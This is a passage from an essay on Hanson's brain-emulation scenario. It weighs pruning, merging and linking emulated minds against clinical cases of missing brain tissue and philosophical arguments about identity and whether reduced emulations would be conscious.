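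In his book, Hanson describes a milder future than in his post. He thinks the brain's complexity makes ems unlikely to lose any big human capacity completely. Particular brain regions may grow or shrink, but he treats larger changes in brain size as a variation on his main scenario.

Part of the apparent conflict disappears if size and complexity differ, as Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *How Good 99% Brains?*. Programmers can measure a part of a software system by its lines of code, which roughly indicate how much understanding it contains, or by the processing and memory it uses. A few lines that run constantly may use most of the processing. Hanson thinks a brain region's volume is more like its use of resources than its lines of code. Engineers could therefore understand 99% of the brain by volume and still be far from understanding the brain.

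The same distinction favours pruning. A bulky region with a simple, repetitive design would be expensive to run but mostly easy to replace. Engineers could remove it, or substitute something cheaper, without understanding the complicated regions around it. They could therefore halve an em's running cost even if nobody could redesign its brain.

But the two forecasts still disagree about the result. An em that had lost 90% of its brain would almost certainly have lost some big capacity, and one that had lost half probably would have too. The forecasts could be reconciled if continuing copies stayed whole and only spurs were cut down. Hanson doesn't say this. He also expects spurs to do most of the work, so his book would then describe the intact minority better than the typical worker.

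A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that if cutting modules is efficient, productive ems might lack the parts of the mind that compete for status or enjoy stories, so Hanson should not expect them to behave much like people. Another commenter asked whether an em with many modules thrown away is still an em. By Hanson's definition, an em has the mental habits and style of the person it came from, but the cut-down lawyer would have them only when looking at a contract.

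### Modular or tangled

Deep cuts are practical only if engineers can separate the parts a job needs from the rest. Hanson debated this in 2016 on a transhumanist mailing list with Rafal Smigrodzki, who had searched for some years for genes that wire part of the brain. Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, granted that the midbrain and the structures below it are "spaghetti-like", with details that genes fix in advance. But he thought the cortex was highly modular and probably used much the same learning method throughout, so that most of its complexity comes from experience.

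Hanson replied that even a small but complicated part could take a long time to replace. In a later message, Smigrodzki agreed that this would be difficult but disagreed about how much it mattered. He said the complicated parts exchange information with the gut, while intelligence depends on the cortex and a few structures connected to it.

In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) thought that abstracting a generic brain from human brains would be extremely hard. He thought it would be as hard as building one clean, general financial system from dozens of old financial programs, using only their machine code and not the readable source code.

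Smigrodzki answered that a brain organises itself from a few principles and that whole sciences describe it, whereas software has some comments from its programmers. He also pointed to brain-machine interfaces, in which a few hundred electrodes and some software let a person move a limb while bypassing the spinal cord and several brain structures. Engineers with access to every cell in an em should be able to do far better, keeping a person's important memories and attitudes and removing the rest.

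Hanson said that nobody knows whether brains are more modular than ordinary software, or whether they work from only a few principles without much other detail. He thought a single interface proved little about how modular they are. He compared clearing out an old em to rejuvenating an old software system by reorganising its code, which programmers find very hard and seldom manage fully.

Jennifer Collinger and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh reported in 2013 that a paralysed woman had learned to control a robotic arm through two 96-electrode grids in her motor cortex. This shows that engineers can read a command before it reaches the spinal cord. The rest of her brain kept running during her thirteen weeks of practice, so the study does not show which parts she could have done without.

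But Hanson's analogy to old software fits redesigning a brain better than cutting pieces out of it. Someone without the source code can still delete a block of an old program and check whether the output is right. Most deletions would crash the program, whereas brains usually keep working after damage and lose some abilities more than others. In that respect a brain is easier to prune than old software, as Smigrodzki expected.

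The effects of damage do spread, however. After a stroke on one side of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, activity often falls in the opposite half of the cerebellum, a separate structure at the back of the head that the stroke did not damage. An engineer who removed a region from an emulation would therefore have to check the whole brain for effects.

The most tangled regions would add little to the cost of running an emulation. Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2009) counted the cells in four male brains and estimated that the average brain has 86 billion neurons, with about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum. The rest of the brain, including the tangled regions that Smigrodzki described as spaghetti, has fewer than one billion neurons and about 8% of the brain's mass. Smigrodzki was wrong to suggest that these parts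 only look after the body, since a small injury to the upper brainstem can put a person in a coma. Engineers would do best to leave them alone and look for savings in the cortex and the cerebellum.

### People with missing brain tissue

Doctors have met a few people who were born without a cerebellum. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang, Sun and Zhang, 2015) describes a 24-year-old woman who went to hospital in China with dizziness and nausea. She had not walked unaided until she was seven, and other people could not understand her speech until she was six. As an adult she walked unsteadily and slurred some words, but she was married and had a daughter. Jonathan Keleher, an American whom National Public Radio interviewed in 2015, also lacks a cerebellum. He had an office job and lived on his own, although he spoke and walked a little awkwardly and needed help learning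 to respond to other people's feelings.

A firm would find this encouraging, because an em that works at a virtual desk has little need for balance. The saving would depend on what drives the cost of emulation. If cost followed the number of neurons, removing the cerebellum would leave *f* at about 0.2, and an em that kept 90% of its output would produce 4.5 times as much per unit of cost. If cost followed mass, *f* would be about 0.9 and the firm would gain nothing. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny and receive only about four inputs each, so a simple cell model might be enough for them, and removing the cerebellum could save little even though it holds most of the brain's neurons.

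Hanson's remark about losing half a brain seems to refer to hemispherectomy, in which surgeons remove or disconnect one side of the cerebrum to stop severe epilepsy. *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports brain scans of six adults who had undergone the operation between the ages of three months and eleven years. All six had good language skills and could chat with the researchers. Their remaining hemisphere had the same brain networks as a typical hemisphere, with stronger connections between networks.

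These six people were doing unusually well. In *Long-term functional outcomes and their predictors after hemispherectomy in 115 children*, Moosa and colleagues (2013) followed up a wider group, on average about six years after surgery. About 83% could walk without help and 70% had satisfactory spoken language, but only 42% could read satisfactorily, and few of those who had reached adulthood had a paid job. For a family, this can be an excellent result, because the seizures had often threatened to leave the child much worse off. But most of the group would be unsuited to a job that involved reading contracts.

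The operation also removes much less than half of a working brain, because by the time of surgery disease has usually damaged the hemisphere being removed, and the healthy side has often begun to take over its functions. A firm that cut half of the lawyer's cerebrum would remove tissue she uses every day.

Some people with hydrocephalus, in which fluid builds up inside the brain and presses it against the skull, seem to manage with even less. The best-known claims come from John Lorber, a paediatrician in Sheffield. Roger Lewin (1980), in the *Science* article *Is Your Brain Really Necessary?*, reported Lorber's account of a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics whose cortex appeared to be only about a millimetre thick. Many of Lorber's patients with fluid filling 95% of the skull were severely disabled, but he said half of this group had IQs above 100.

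Other specialists told Lewin that such scans are hard to interpret, and no full scientific account of the student ever appeared. Fluid can stretch and squash a brain without destroying most of its neurons, so a layer that looks thin on a scan may contain many more cells than its thickness suggests. Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier (2007) described a better-documented case in *Brain of a white-collar worker*. The patient was a 44-year-old French civil servant, married with two children, who went to hospital with weakness in his left leg. Doctors found that his skull was largely filled with fluid. His IQ was 75, well below average. Press reports said he had lost most of his brain, but the scans could not establish that.

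The journal retracted a later review of such cases, *Revisiting hydrocephalus as a model to study brain resilience* (2012), so it is no help here. Cases of hydrocephalus show that a brain can work in an unusual shape, and perhaps with much less white matter, the fibres that connect its regions. But we can't reliably estimate from them how many neurons a skilled worker can lose.

### What adults lose and what tests miss

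Nearly all the striking recoveries begin in childhood, when the brain is still growing and can rewire itself over several years. The woman without a cerebellum took seven years to walk, and the six people Kliemann and colleagues scanned had grown up with one hemisphere. An em of a working lawyer would have an adult brain, with language already settled, most likely in the left hemisphere. Losing that hemisphere would put her in the position of a man of 47 who lost his in an operation for a tumour (Smith 1966). At first he could produce hardly more than swear words and short phrases, though he understood some speech and slowly recovered a little of his own.

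Adults can adapt more if they lose brain tissue gradually. *Contrasting acute and slow-growing lesions* (Desmurget, Bonnetblanc and Duffau, 2007) compares strokes with slow-growing tumours. A stroke in an important area often causes lasting damage, but surgeons can sometimes remove a slow-growing tumour from a similar place with little permanent loss, because nearby or matching areas have had years to take over. Engineers could copy this by weakening a region a little at a time while the lawyer kept practising. Five subjective years of practice would cost about 44,000*c*, which is a small cost per copy if the firm then copies the result thousands of times.

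Whether regrowth worked would depend on how well the emulation reproduced slow changes in the brain's wiring as well as its moment-to-moment signals. An em accurate enough to work for an hour might still be unable to regrow anything.

Some of an adult's brain can be removed even if nothing regrows. About a quarter of the human cortex deals mainly with vision. A lawyer who lost those areas in an accident would be blind, but she could listen to contracts and go on practising law. For an em, this sort of cut looks safest because the lost function is a way of taking in information, and another sense can replace it. If the cut left *f* at 0.8 and an em lawyer worked 10% more slowly by ear, her output per unit of cost would rise by about an eighth. That gain would be worth having in a competitive market, but it is much smaller than the gains Hanson's percentages imply.

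Ems doing harder work seem able to spare less of their brains. Karl Lashley (1929), in *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence*, removed different amounts of cortex from rats and tested them in mazes. The more he removed, the more mistakes they made, and the effect was much larger in difficult mazes than in easy ones. Later researchers found more specialisation in the cortex than Lashley believed, and maze running in rats is a poor model of practising contract law. But his result agrees with the corrected logic-gate puzzle, and together they suggest that an em who checks invoices could still work after losing much more of its brain than one who drafts treaties.

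Someone can also score well on tests after losing the ability to do a job. *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation* (Eslinger and Damasio, 1985) describes an accountant known as EVR. At 35 he had a tumour removed, along with tissue on both sides of the lower front of his brain. Afterwards he still scored far above average on intelligence tests and could talk sensibly about business and moral problems. But he lost one job after another, went bankrupt in a venture that others had warned him against, and could spend hours deciding where to have dinner.

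In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, Shallice and Burgess (1991) found the same gap between test results and everyday performance in three people with injuries at the front of the brain. All three did well on standard intelligence tests. But when they were sent to do a few simple errands in a shopping street, they worked inefficiently and broke the rules they had agreed to follow, because nobody was there to tell them what to do next.

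A firm could design better tests, but it would have little reason to do so for spurs. A spur has one task, an hour to do it, and instructions for what to do next. EVR might have done that hour's work very well, so a search that scored copies on single contracts would tend to classify the parts of the brain that were damaged in EVR as unnecessary in the lawyer too. Those parts let her feelings and long-term plans affect her choices. A copy without them could still read the page, remember the law and mark the right clauses, so its work would not reveal that it could no longer run its own life.

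## Merging copies and sharing mental functions between minds

Suppose one of the lawyer's spurs discovers that a standard insurance clause fails whenever the client rents its offices. The spur can report this, but it cannot write down the feel it has acquired for such clauses. Merging would save both. Engineers would add what the spur's brain had learned to the brain of the continuing lawyer, who would then remember the contract as if she had read it herself.

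A clan could afford to pay well for this because, as with training, every later copy would share the gain. A lesson that made the thousand plumbers 0.01% more productive would be worth about 73*c* over a year. But if a thousand copies learned the same thing about taps, merging a second one would add almost nothing.

Merging would also benefit the spur. The main reason for thinking that a spur loses more than a memory when it ends is that nobody later develops out of it, and a merged spur would have such a successor. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* suggested that a group of copies that can no longer pay to run all its members could merge one copy's memories into a similar copy instead of deleting it, though the commenter did not know whether this was feasible.

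### Combining two sets of changes

Engineers would have one great advantage, which is the saved state that both copies started from. Programmers who have edited the same file separately use a shared earlier version to combine their work, and engineers could try the same method on a brain:

1. Take the state saved at nine o'clock and the states of both copies at ten.
2. For every connection between neurons, subtract its strength at nine from its strength in each copy. This gives two lists of changes.
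3. Discard the changes that have nothing to do with learning. Connections also drift by themselves, so engineers could run more copies through an uneventful hour to see how much drift to expect.
4. Add what remains of both lists to the state saved at nine.

The last step is the hardest because both copies may have changed the same connection. If only one copy changed it, the merged brain can use the new strength. But suppose a connection had a strength of 10 at nine o'clock, the spur raised it to 14 and the continuing lawyer lowered it to 6. Adding both changes gives 10 again, as if neither had learned anything. Each memory depends on many connections, and each connection takes part in many memories, so a clash like this would slightly blur a number of memories, including some from years before the split.

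Two copies can also learn conflicting lessons even when the changes to their neural connections are compatible. One copy of a lawyer may come to trust a client in the same hour that another catches him lying. The merged lawyer would remember both experiences but would never have weighed them against each other, so she would have to think it over, as people do when two friends give them different accounts of somebody.

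Both problems grow as copies diverge. If a spur and another copy have each changed one connection in a thousand at random, only one in a thousand of the spur's changes will fall on a connection that the other copy has also changed. If each has changed a fifth of its connections, one in five will. Changes in real copies would probably overlap more, because two lawyers reading contracts use much the same cells. Merging many spurs at once is harder. If a thousand spurs have each changed one connection in a thousand, about 63% of any spur's changes will clash with a change in at least one of the others.

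Later learning also builds on earlier learning. If two copies have been apart for a year, one copy's memory of a trial in December may depend on an opinion it formed about the judge in March. To move that memory to the other copy, engineers would also have to move the opinion and whatever the opinion depended on, until they were moving most of what made the two copies different.

Hanson assumes that engineers can tweak ems but not combine them, so a world with cheap merging is best treated as a variation on his main scenario. A tweak can change one setting across a whole brain region, while merging means handling an enormous number of tiny changes that nobody understands. The assumption seems safest for copies that have run separately for years. Engineers might be able to merge copies that split an hour ago by using the arithmetic above and a great deal of trial and error, deleting the merged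 minds that turned out badly.

Even a perfect method of merging would have limits. If learning causes the loss of flexibility that Hanson expects in ageing ems, learning gained through merging would cause it too. A plumber who remembered all 14.6 million hours that his copies worked in twenty years would have more than 1,600 years of plumbing experience. His clan would do better to merge the memory of a rare fault and leave out the routine tap repairs, so most of what most spurs experienced would still be lost.

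### Reading the surface of another mind

Hanson does include a weaker kind of exchange, which he calls mindreading. Two ems put matching areas of their brains into the same activation state, meaning the same pattern of cells firing, and each can then read the surface of the other's mind. Mindreading copies only the activation state, which is closer to what a brain is thinking at the moment, and not the connections that hold what it has learned over a lifetime.

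If the spur reviews the insurance clause in its last few minutes, the operator could copy the activity in some of its brain areas into the same areas of the continuing lawyer's brain. She would remain a separate person but would have the spur's thought, or something close to it, including images and hunches that are hard to put into words. She would then remember it in the ordinary way, because her own brain would do the learning, and nobody would have to reconcile two sets of connections.

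Mindreading should work best between copies that split recently, since the same cells will mean almost the same thing in both. Ems from different clans have no such cell-by-cell match and would need a program to translate between them. Mindreading also takes time. If each of the plumber's thousand copies spent ten minutes showing him its day, he would need 167 hours to get through them all, so he would have to choose a few.

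### One em with two pasts

A merged em would remember being in two places at once. The best-known discussion of what that would be like is in Parfit's *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, a reprinted chapter of his book. It starts with people whose surgeons cut the fibres joining the two hemispheres of the brain to control severe epilepsy. In a simplified version of the tests psychologists gave them, a patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right, and is asked to write down the only colour he can see. One hand writes "red" and the other writes "blue". Parfit concluded that such patients have two streams of consciousness, each unaware of what the other is experiencing.

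He then imagined being able to divide his own mind by raising an eyebrow, and to reunite it by lowering one. He is sitting a physics exam with fifteen minutes left and can think of two ways to answer the last question. He divides his mind for ten minutes and works on one calculation with each hand. In each stream he loses half of his visual field and the feeling in one arm, but otherwise notices no break. He can see his other hand writing and may wonder how that calculation is going, just as he might wonder about the person at the next desk. When he reunites his mind, he suddenly seems to remember doing both calculations, each while unaware of doing the other. He then writes out the better answer.

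Parfit argued that only one person sat the exam. Otherwise he must have stopped existing for ten minutes while two other people each did a calculation, believed they were him, and vanished. It is no better to say that he did one calculation and a stranger did the other, because in each stream he might have thought that somebody else was doing the other calculation. Afterwards he would remember both thoughts and have no reason to believe one over the other. Someone who divided and reunited often would come to take it for granted, in each stream, that he was also working in the other.

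By this reasoning, a lawyer who merged with her spur after an hour should say that she read the contract and sat through a meeting, both at ten o'clock, and that neither copy was more truly her. If merging were routine, a spur would expect to be remembered and would have much less reason to mind the end of its hour. However, the employer would decide how much to merge, so a spur might be only partly remembered. For example, its lesson about insurance clauses might survive, but not its boredom and second thoughts.

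Parfit's exam is also an easier case than merging. Each hemisphere keeps its own memories in its own tissue, so reuniting them only reopens a connection. The lawyer's engineers would have to write two hours of memories into one brain, and they might make mistakes. If she seemed to remember the client from her meeting signing the contract that her spur had read, she would be wise to check the recording.

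After two copies have been separated for a long time, it is harder for the merged em to say "I did both." For such cases Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, adopted the idea of a quasi-memory from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. A quasi-memory is an apparent memory that comes from a real experience in the way memories normally do, but the experience may have been someone else's. A person who knew that some of his memories came from others would think, "Someone, probably I, did that." An em who merged with a copy that had spent a year in another firm would need to remember in this more guarded way.

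Parfit also considered two different people fusing into one. The resulting person could have quasi-memories of both lives, but not all of both people's traits. If one admires the architect Palladio and plans to visit Venice, and the other admires the painter Giotto and plans to visit Padua, the new person can have both tastes and both plans. If one loves red hair and always votes Conservative, and the other hates it and always votes Labour, Parfit supposed that these traits would cancel out, leaving someone indifferent to red hair with no fixed party. He thought only very self-satisfied people would regard losing some of their traits as dying. He considered fusion neither clearly survival nor clearly death, and concluded that survival can be a matter of degree.

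Opposite desires in a brain may not cancel out like opposite numbers. The merged person might be torn, or might vote differently depending on which memories come to mind. Parfit suggested that a couple might try a "trial fusion" first, and ems could do this by merging saved copies of themselves, asking the resulting person how it felt, and then deciding whether to merge. The person they asked would then either end or go on living as a third em, and might have a preference between the two.

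Merging with somebody else also raises the question of where one person stops. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined surgeons replacing his cells with cells modelled on Greta Garbo's. After a few replacements he would still be himself, with a new liking for acting. After nearly all of them, the person who woke up would be Garbo with a few of his memories. He could not believe that one extra cell somewhere in between would make the difference between living and dying. He concluded that "Is it me?" is an empty question in the middle cases, because someone who knew every fact about the memories and the cells would have nothing left to find out. A court deciding whether a half-merged lawyer owed a debt would still have to draw a line somewhere.

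### Minds that stay connected

Engineers might link two running brains instead of merging them. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, call the result a coalescence. It could range from an occasional exchange of information to a complete union in which the original minds share everything they know. Sotala and Valpola argue that if cutting the fibres between an epilepsy patient's hemispheres makes two minds out of one, then adding enough fibres between two brains should make one mind out of two. Between 200 and 250 million fibres join a person's hemispheres, so they think two brains would need at least millions of links.

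Linking two biological brains is a formidable surgical problem. Adding a link between two ems on the same computer might be no different from adding one inside either of them. But the links would not work at once, because each brain area has to learn how signals from another area relate to its own input. Sotala and Valpola expect joining an artificial extension to a brain to take at least days, and more likely months or years.

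In one example, an economist links minds with a physicist. There may be a connection between their subjects that only somebody who knows both deeply would notice. The physicist could explain his subject, but that would take a long time, and the economist would have to know beforehand that it was worth hearing. Linked minds would simply notice the connection. They could also trust each other, since neither could hide a plan to cheat. The 2009 mailing-list post *Individualistic upload societies realistic?* argues more generally that brains work well partly because their parts share information quickly, so societies of uploads that did the same would outcompete the rest.

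Sotala and Valpola believe that the brain areas in a linked pair would compete over what to represent until they all settled on the same thing, which is how they think attention works in an ordinary brain. Two brains joined directly would therefore have one train of thought between them. In an em economy, such a pair would cost 2*c* an hour and would have to do more than twice the work of one em to be worth running. The economist and the physicist might do that on the right problem, though two plumbers would not.

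Sotala and Valpola therefore prefer to connect minds through an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain that could keep several trains of thought separate while storing what they learned in one shared set of connections. A thousand spurs could then learn from one another as they worked, without ever needing to be merged. Each train of thought would still need its own computing, so the clan would keep what its spurs learned but would not need less hardware. Contradictory lessons would also still be stored in the same connections. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that they skip many of the details.

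Many people would refuse to link their minds. Some would want to keep their own secrets or secrets that others had told them. An enemy could also plant a mind with a hidden flaw in a group about to link. Even friends might find they agreed less than they thought. In one example, two minds join to promote communism and discover that one wants Lenin's version and the other Mao's.

Sotala and Valpola doubt that reluctance to link minds would hold back the change. Employers might fill a whole profession with copies of a willing worker who was only a tenth of a percent better than the next best. Any advantage from linking could therefore spread minds that don't care about remaining separate people. They compare the result with bacteria, which take up useful genes from one another and have no reason to protect a genetic identity. People might give their memories to public stores, and others would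 absorb them to gain the skills they contained. In the extreme case, all the linked groups would share nearly all their knowledge and differ only in their basic goals. It might then make more sense to talk about the goals than about the people who held them.

That extreme case requires people to pass on knowledge without passing on wishes, and Sotala and Valpola list whether this is possible as an open question. Hanson gives a reason to doubt it in his objection to Shulman's superorganisms, where he suspects that values can't easily be separated from everything else a mind has learned. If knowledge and wishes are passed on together, people who traded many memories would also grow alike in their goals, so anyone who cared about her goals would have a strong reason to trade sparingly. People would then stay distinct longest in the clans that were most careful about which memories they took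 in.

### Specialists that serve many minds

Ems could lose their distinctness without linking or merging. According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom suggests that in the long run artificial minds may outsource many parts of their thinking and so become more alike. Today a company that hires an accountant has to hire a whole mind, but in Bostrom's scenario a supplier could sell a single mental function, such as arithmetic, drafting or judging what a jury will believe. A thousand clans of lawyers who each had their own way of predicting a jury's reaction would lose that difference if they all bought the prediction from the same supplier.

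Suppliers of mental functions would make pruning more practical, and pruning would bring them more customers. A firm cannot cut a faculty that its lawyer needs for even three minutes an hour unless a supplier can provide it for those three minutes. Once the firm makes the cut, its pruned copies depend on the supplier, which can use the extra revenue to improve. The next firm then has a better reason to make the same cut. Reversing the cut is awkward, because a copy without the faculty is badly placed to judge how well the supplier performs it.

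Suppose the faculty takes up a fifth of the lawyer's running cost. If she keeps it, it costs 0.2*c* an hour. If one shared version serves twenty spurs for three minutes each, it costs each of them 0.01*c*, and a spur's total cost falls from *c* to 0.81*c*. But the lawyer must explain each question to the supplier and understand the answer, and the supplier must spend time on its side of the exchange. If both spend the same number of minutes, and the lawyer does nothing else during them, her output per unit of cost compares with that of a whole spur as follows:

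| Minutes per hour spent explaining | Output per unit of cost (whole spur = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.11 |
| 9.5 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.87 |

So sharing a faculty stops saving money at about nine and a half minutes of use an hour. If nobody can run the faculty by itself and the supplier has to be a whole em, the limit is four and a half minutes. The wait for an answer hardly matters, since the supplier can run a thousand times faster for about the same cost per answer. The expense comes from context, meaning everything the supplier has to know before it can give a useful answer.

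Some mental functions can be outsourced with very little context. A supplier needs only the figures to add up a column. To judge whether a lawyer's client of twenty years is hiding something, it would need to know how he usually talks, what he said last spring and what his partner thinks of him. The lawyer could easily spend an hour explaining this to save three minutes of thought, and she would have to share much that her client told her in confidence. She would therefore outsource arithmetic long before her judgement of people.

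Bostrom recognises in *Superintelligence* that the obstacle could be more serious. A mathematics module might work only with the language module that developed alongside it, in which case transferring parts of a mind would hardly work. The tangled signals between areas of the human brain give this some support. The main reason to doubt it is that people already combine their abilities through ordinary language, which is a slow channel.

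Language might not remain the only channel between minds. Sotala and Valpola imagine a standard way of linking brains, which each person would have to learn once, like a language, and could then use with strangers. An em clan could spread the cost of learning it over every copy. Six subjective months of practice would cost about 4,400*c*, or 0.44*c* for each of ten thousand spurs. If the lawyer could then pass a whole situation to a supplier in a second, the limit of nine and a half minutes would seldom matter, and firms could cut faculties they had kept because explaining each situation to a supplier was too expensive. She and every other lawyer who used the supplier would also have learned to represent their clients in the form it accepts.

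## Whether a reduced emulation would still be conscious

A spur that had lost half its brain might correctly mark every risky clause in a contract without experiencing anything. Whether this is possible depends on what consciousness requires. An em is conscious in the relevant sense if there is something it is like to be her, so that the page looks a certain way to her and she feels bored by a dull contract. Philosophers disagree about whether even a complete em would be conscious in this sense.

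### The complete emulation

On his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, sets out the most common argument that an emulation would be conscious. He imagines an engineer replacing one of his neurons with an electronic device that receives the same signals from neighbouring cells and sends the same signals on. The rest of his brain would get the same input as before, so he would behave the same way. The engineer then replaces the other neurons one by one. If Karnofsky noticed his thoughts growing less vivid, he could say so, but that would be a change in behaviour, which the devices rule out, so he would notice nothing. Finally, the engineer takes the network of devices out of his head and connects it to a virtual world, creating a digital version of him.

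Strictly, this shows only that he would never notice a loss of experience, which could still occur. The philosopher David Chalmers considers what such a loss would involve. If experience faded as the devices went in, then halfway through the process a ripe tomato might look pale pink to someone who sincerely called it bright red. That person would be attentive, rational and completely wrong about his own experience. Chalmers thinks this is possible but very hard to believe.

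Karnofsky also imagines meeting his digital copy, which would insist that it was conscious even after he showed it the computer it ran on. Since the copy reasons as he does from the same facts, he sees no rational basis for believing himself and not the copy. A sceptic can reply that an accurate copy would insist on this whether or not it felt anything, but that reply applies equally well to other people.

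In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that a mind can run on any material with the right computational structure, and that a sufficiently accurate em would be conscious. They also tentatively suggest that becoming an em could be a way of surviving, like waking from a coma.

The philosopher John Searle held that brains produce consciousness through their particular biology, somewhat as stomachs digest food. He noted that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Others answer that a simulated calculator really does add, so the dispute is partly about whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition. Someone who shares Searle's view could accept most of Karnofsky's story and still reject its ending, on the grounds that the devices in the skull exchange real electrical signals, whereas a program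 only calculates what those signals would be.

Karnofsky believes this view, known as biological naturalism, is unpopular. He cites a survey in which 56.5% of philosophers accepted physicalism, the view that the mind is physical, and 27.1% rejected it. From his impression of the field, he expects most of the physicalists to agree with him about simulated people, but the survey did not measure this.

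Hanson tries to stay out of this dispute. He says that other writers ask whether an em would be conscious, while he asks what kind of society ems would live in. In his review on Econlib, Bryan Caplan complained that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". He thought the book assumed from the start that ems were as human as its readers, because it said so little about biological humans. He suggested that a neutral author would have divided the book evenly between ems and biological humans.

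Hanson replied that these were complaints about language and emphasis. He said nobody would want to read a book that kept replacing "people" with a long phrase about machines that act like humans. He added that giving biological humans and ems equal coverage would make the book very short, because little happens to biological humans in the em era. Caplan answered in a further Econlib post that biological humans become fabulously wealthy almost overnight, which is not a small event. He thought Hanson's focus made sense only if ems were literally conscious.

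Caplan's objection weakens Hanson's judgements about how ems would fare more than it weakens his economics. The predictions about wages, copying and clans require only that ems behave like people, so they would hold even if ems felt nothing. But Hanson also says that poor ems would be spared hunger and pain and would have excellent entertainment, which is good for them only if they are conscious.

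### What a cut changes

Even if Hanson is right to assume that every complete em is conscious, it does not follow that a pruned em is, because Karnofsky's argument covers only changes that leave every signal in the brain the same.

Engineers might try to extend the argument to a program that replaces a missing area's signals. If the program sent exactly what the area would have sent, the lawyer would behave as before and could never complain of a loss. But the argument weakens as the replaced piece gets bigger. A device that replaces one neuron preserves the rest of the brain's organisation down to the single cell, whereas a program that replaces a whole area reproduces only the signals that cross its border, perhaps by a much shorter route. If one program replaced the entire brain, the result would be a simulation of the lawyer, not an emulation. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined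 an extreme case, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous list. Few people think such a machine would have experiences.

A reduced emulation's organisation gives more reason to doubt that it is conscious than its size does. Bostrom and Shulman think that significant consciousness requires significant computation, but they also think that dogs, pigs, monkeys and crows are more likely than not conscious. An em with a tenth of a human's neurons would have 8.6 billion, more than a rhesus monkey, which has about 6.4 billion. But the monkey's neurons form a complete brain, while the em would have only the neurons that a firm had found useful.

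### An economy with nobody in it

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a future full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything alive today, none of them conscious. He calls this "a society of economic miracles and technological awesomeness, with nobody there to benefit", and compares it to a Disneyland with no children. Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014) points out that the passage belongs to a scenario much like Hanson's, in which billions or trillions of digital agents compete for a bare living. Bostrom had described a route to such a future ten years earlier, in the section of *The Future of Human Evolution* headed "The Mindless Outsourcers". There he imagined people uploading and copying themselves, and engineers later isolating single mental modules and connecting them to modules from other uploads.

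This image can make three outcomes easy to confuse. A pruned em might have no experience at all, which is the outcome Bostrom describes. It might have a narrower experience than the person it came from. Or its remaining parts might have several experiences, with no single subject who has them all.

Neurologists see patients whose experience is narrower than normal. After damage to the visual cortex, some people report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess what is there more accurately than chance would allow. Others cannot recognise faces, or ignore everything on one side of the room. *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness and Attention* cites such conditions as evidence that injury can abolish particular features of experience. These people are plainly still conscious. Neurologists have also seen divided experience, in the epilepsy patients whose two hands wrote down two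 different colours.

The distinction affects who could be harmed and how many. Bostrom and Shulman count the number of copies as one way the amount of experience can grow. If a firm replaced 1,000 complete spurs with 10,000 reduced ones that each needed a tenth of the computing power, and each was still conscious, the same hardware would hold ten times as many subjects. If the cuts had also divided each spur's experience in two, there would be 20,000 subjects, half of whom might be unable to speak. An economy that looked like Bostrom's empty Disneyland could therefore contain a very large number of conscious subjects.

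The philosopher Thomas Metzinger treats human consciousness as meeting many separate constraints, only some of which another system might meet. A contributor to a collection he co-edited uses the term "fragmented minds" for systems that have only some of a human mind's abilities, perhaps at a much higher level than any human. The contributor's example is a robot that finds fulfilment in serving people, which would be possible only if its makers left out something like the wish to shape its own life. A pruned em would be a fragmented mind that engineers made by removing parts of a full emulation.

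Knowing that a system is only a fragment of a mind does not tell us whether it is conscious. Metzinger's ethical test is whether the system can experience the frustration of its preferences as its own. A spur might lose her painting, her friends' faces and her plans for old age and still meet this test, if she kept her dread of missing a clause in a contract. Living in that state might be worse for her than having no experience.

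### What the theories say a mind must keep

Researchers have several rival theories of which brain processes make an experience conscious, and they would draw the line in different places.

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain contains many specialised processes that work unconsciously and in parallel. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store, the workspace, which makes it available to all of them at once. *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing*, which is critical of the theory, describes the store as lasting only seconds. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others located the workspace in long-range connections between the front of the brain, the parietal areas toward the back of the head, and the higher sensory areas. If the theory is right, an em would have to keep that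 network and some of the specialised processes that feed it to remain conscious.

Neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires less. When light reaches the eye, signals travel from the early visual areas to later ones, and in Lamme's theory this forward pass is not conscious. Experience arises when the later areas send signals back and the two sets of areas begin to influence each other. An em would have to keep such loops in at least one of its senses to be conscious.

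According to higher-order theories, seeing a red light is conscious only if the mind also represents itself as seeing it. To stay conscious, a pruned em would have to keep the parts that monitor its own mental states, which many supporters place in the prefrontal cortex. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure and not to the program it runs, so its main supporters would say that no em on an ordinary computer is conscious, pruned or not.

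The table applies the other three theories to four faculties a firm might remove. The entries are inferences from the theories, and most of the theories' supporters have not discussed pruned ems.

| Faculty removed | Global workspace | Recurrent processing | Higher-order theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | Still conscious | Still conscious | Still conscious |
| Default mode network | Doubtful, because some of its areas may belong to the workspace | Still conscious of sights and sounds | Doubtful, because it may help the mind represent its own states |
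| Language | Conscious without inner speech | Still conscious | Probably conscious, unless representing one's own states takes words |
| Long-term memory | Conscious of the present | Still conscious | Probably conscious, with a thinner sense of self |

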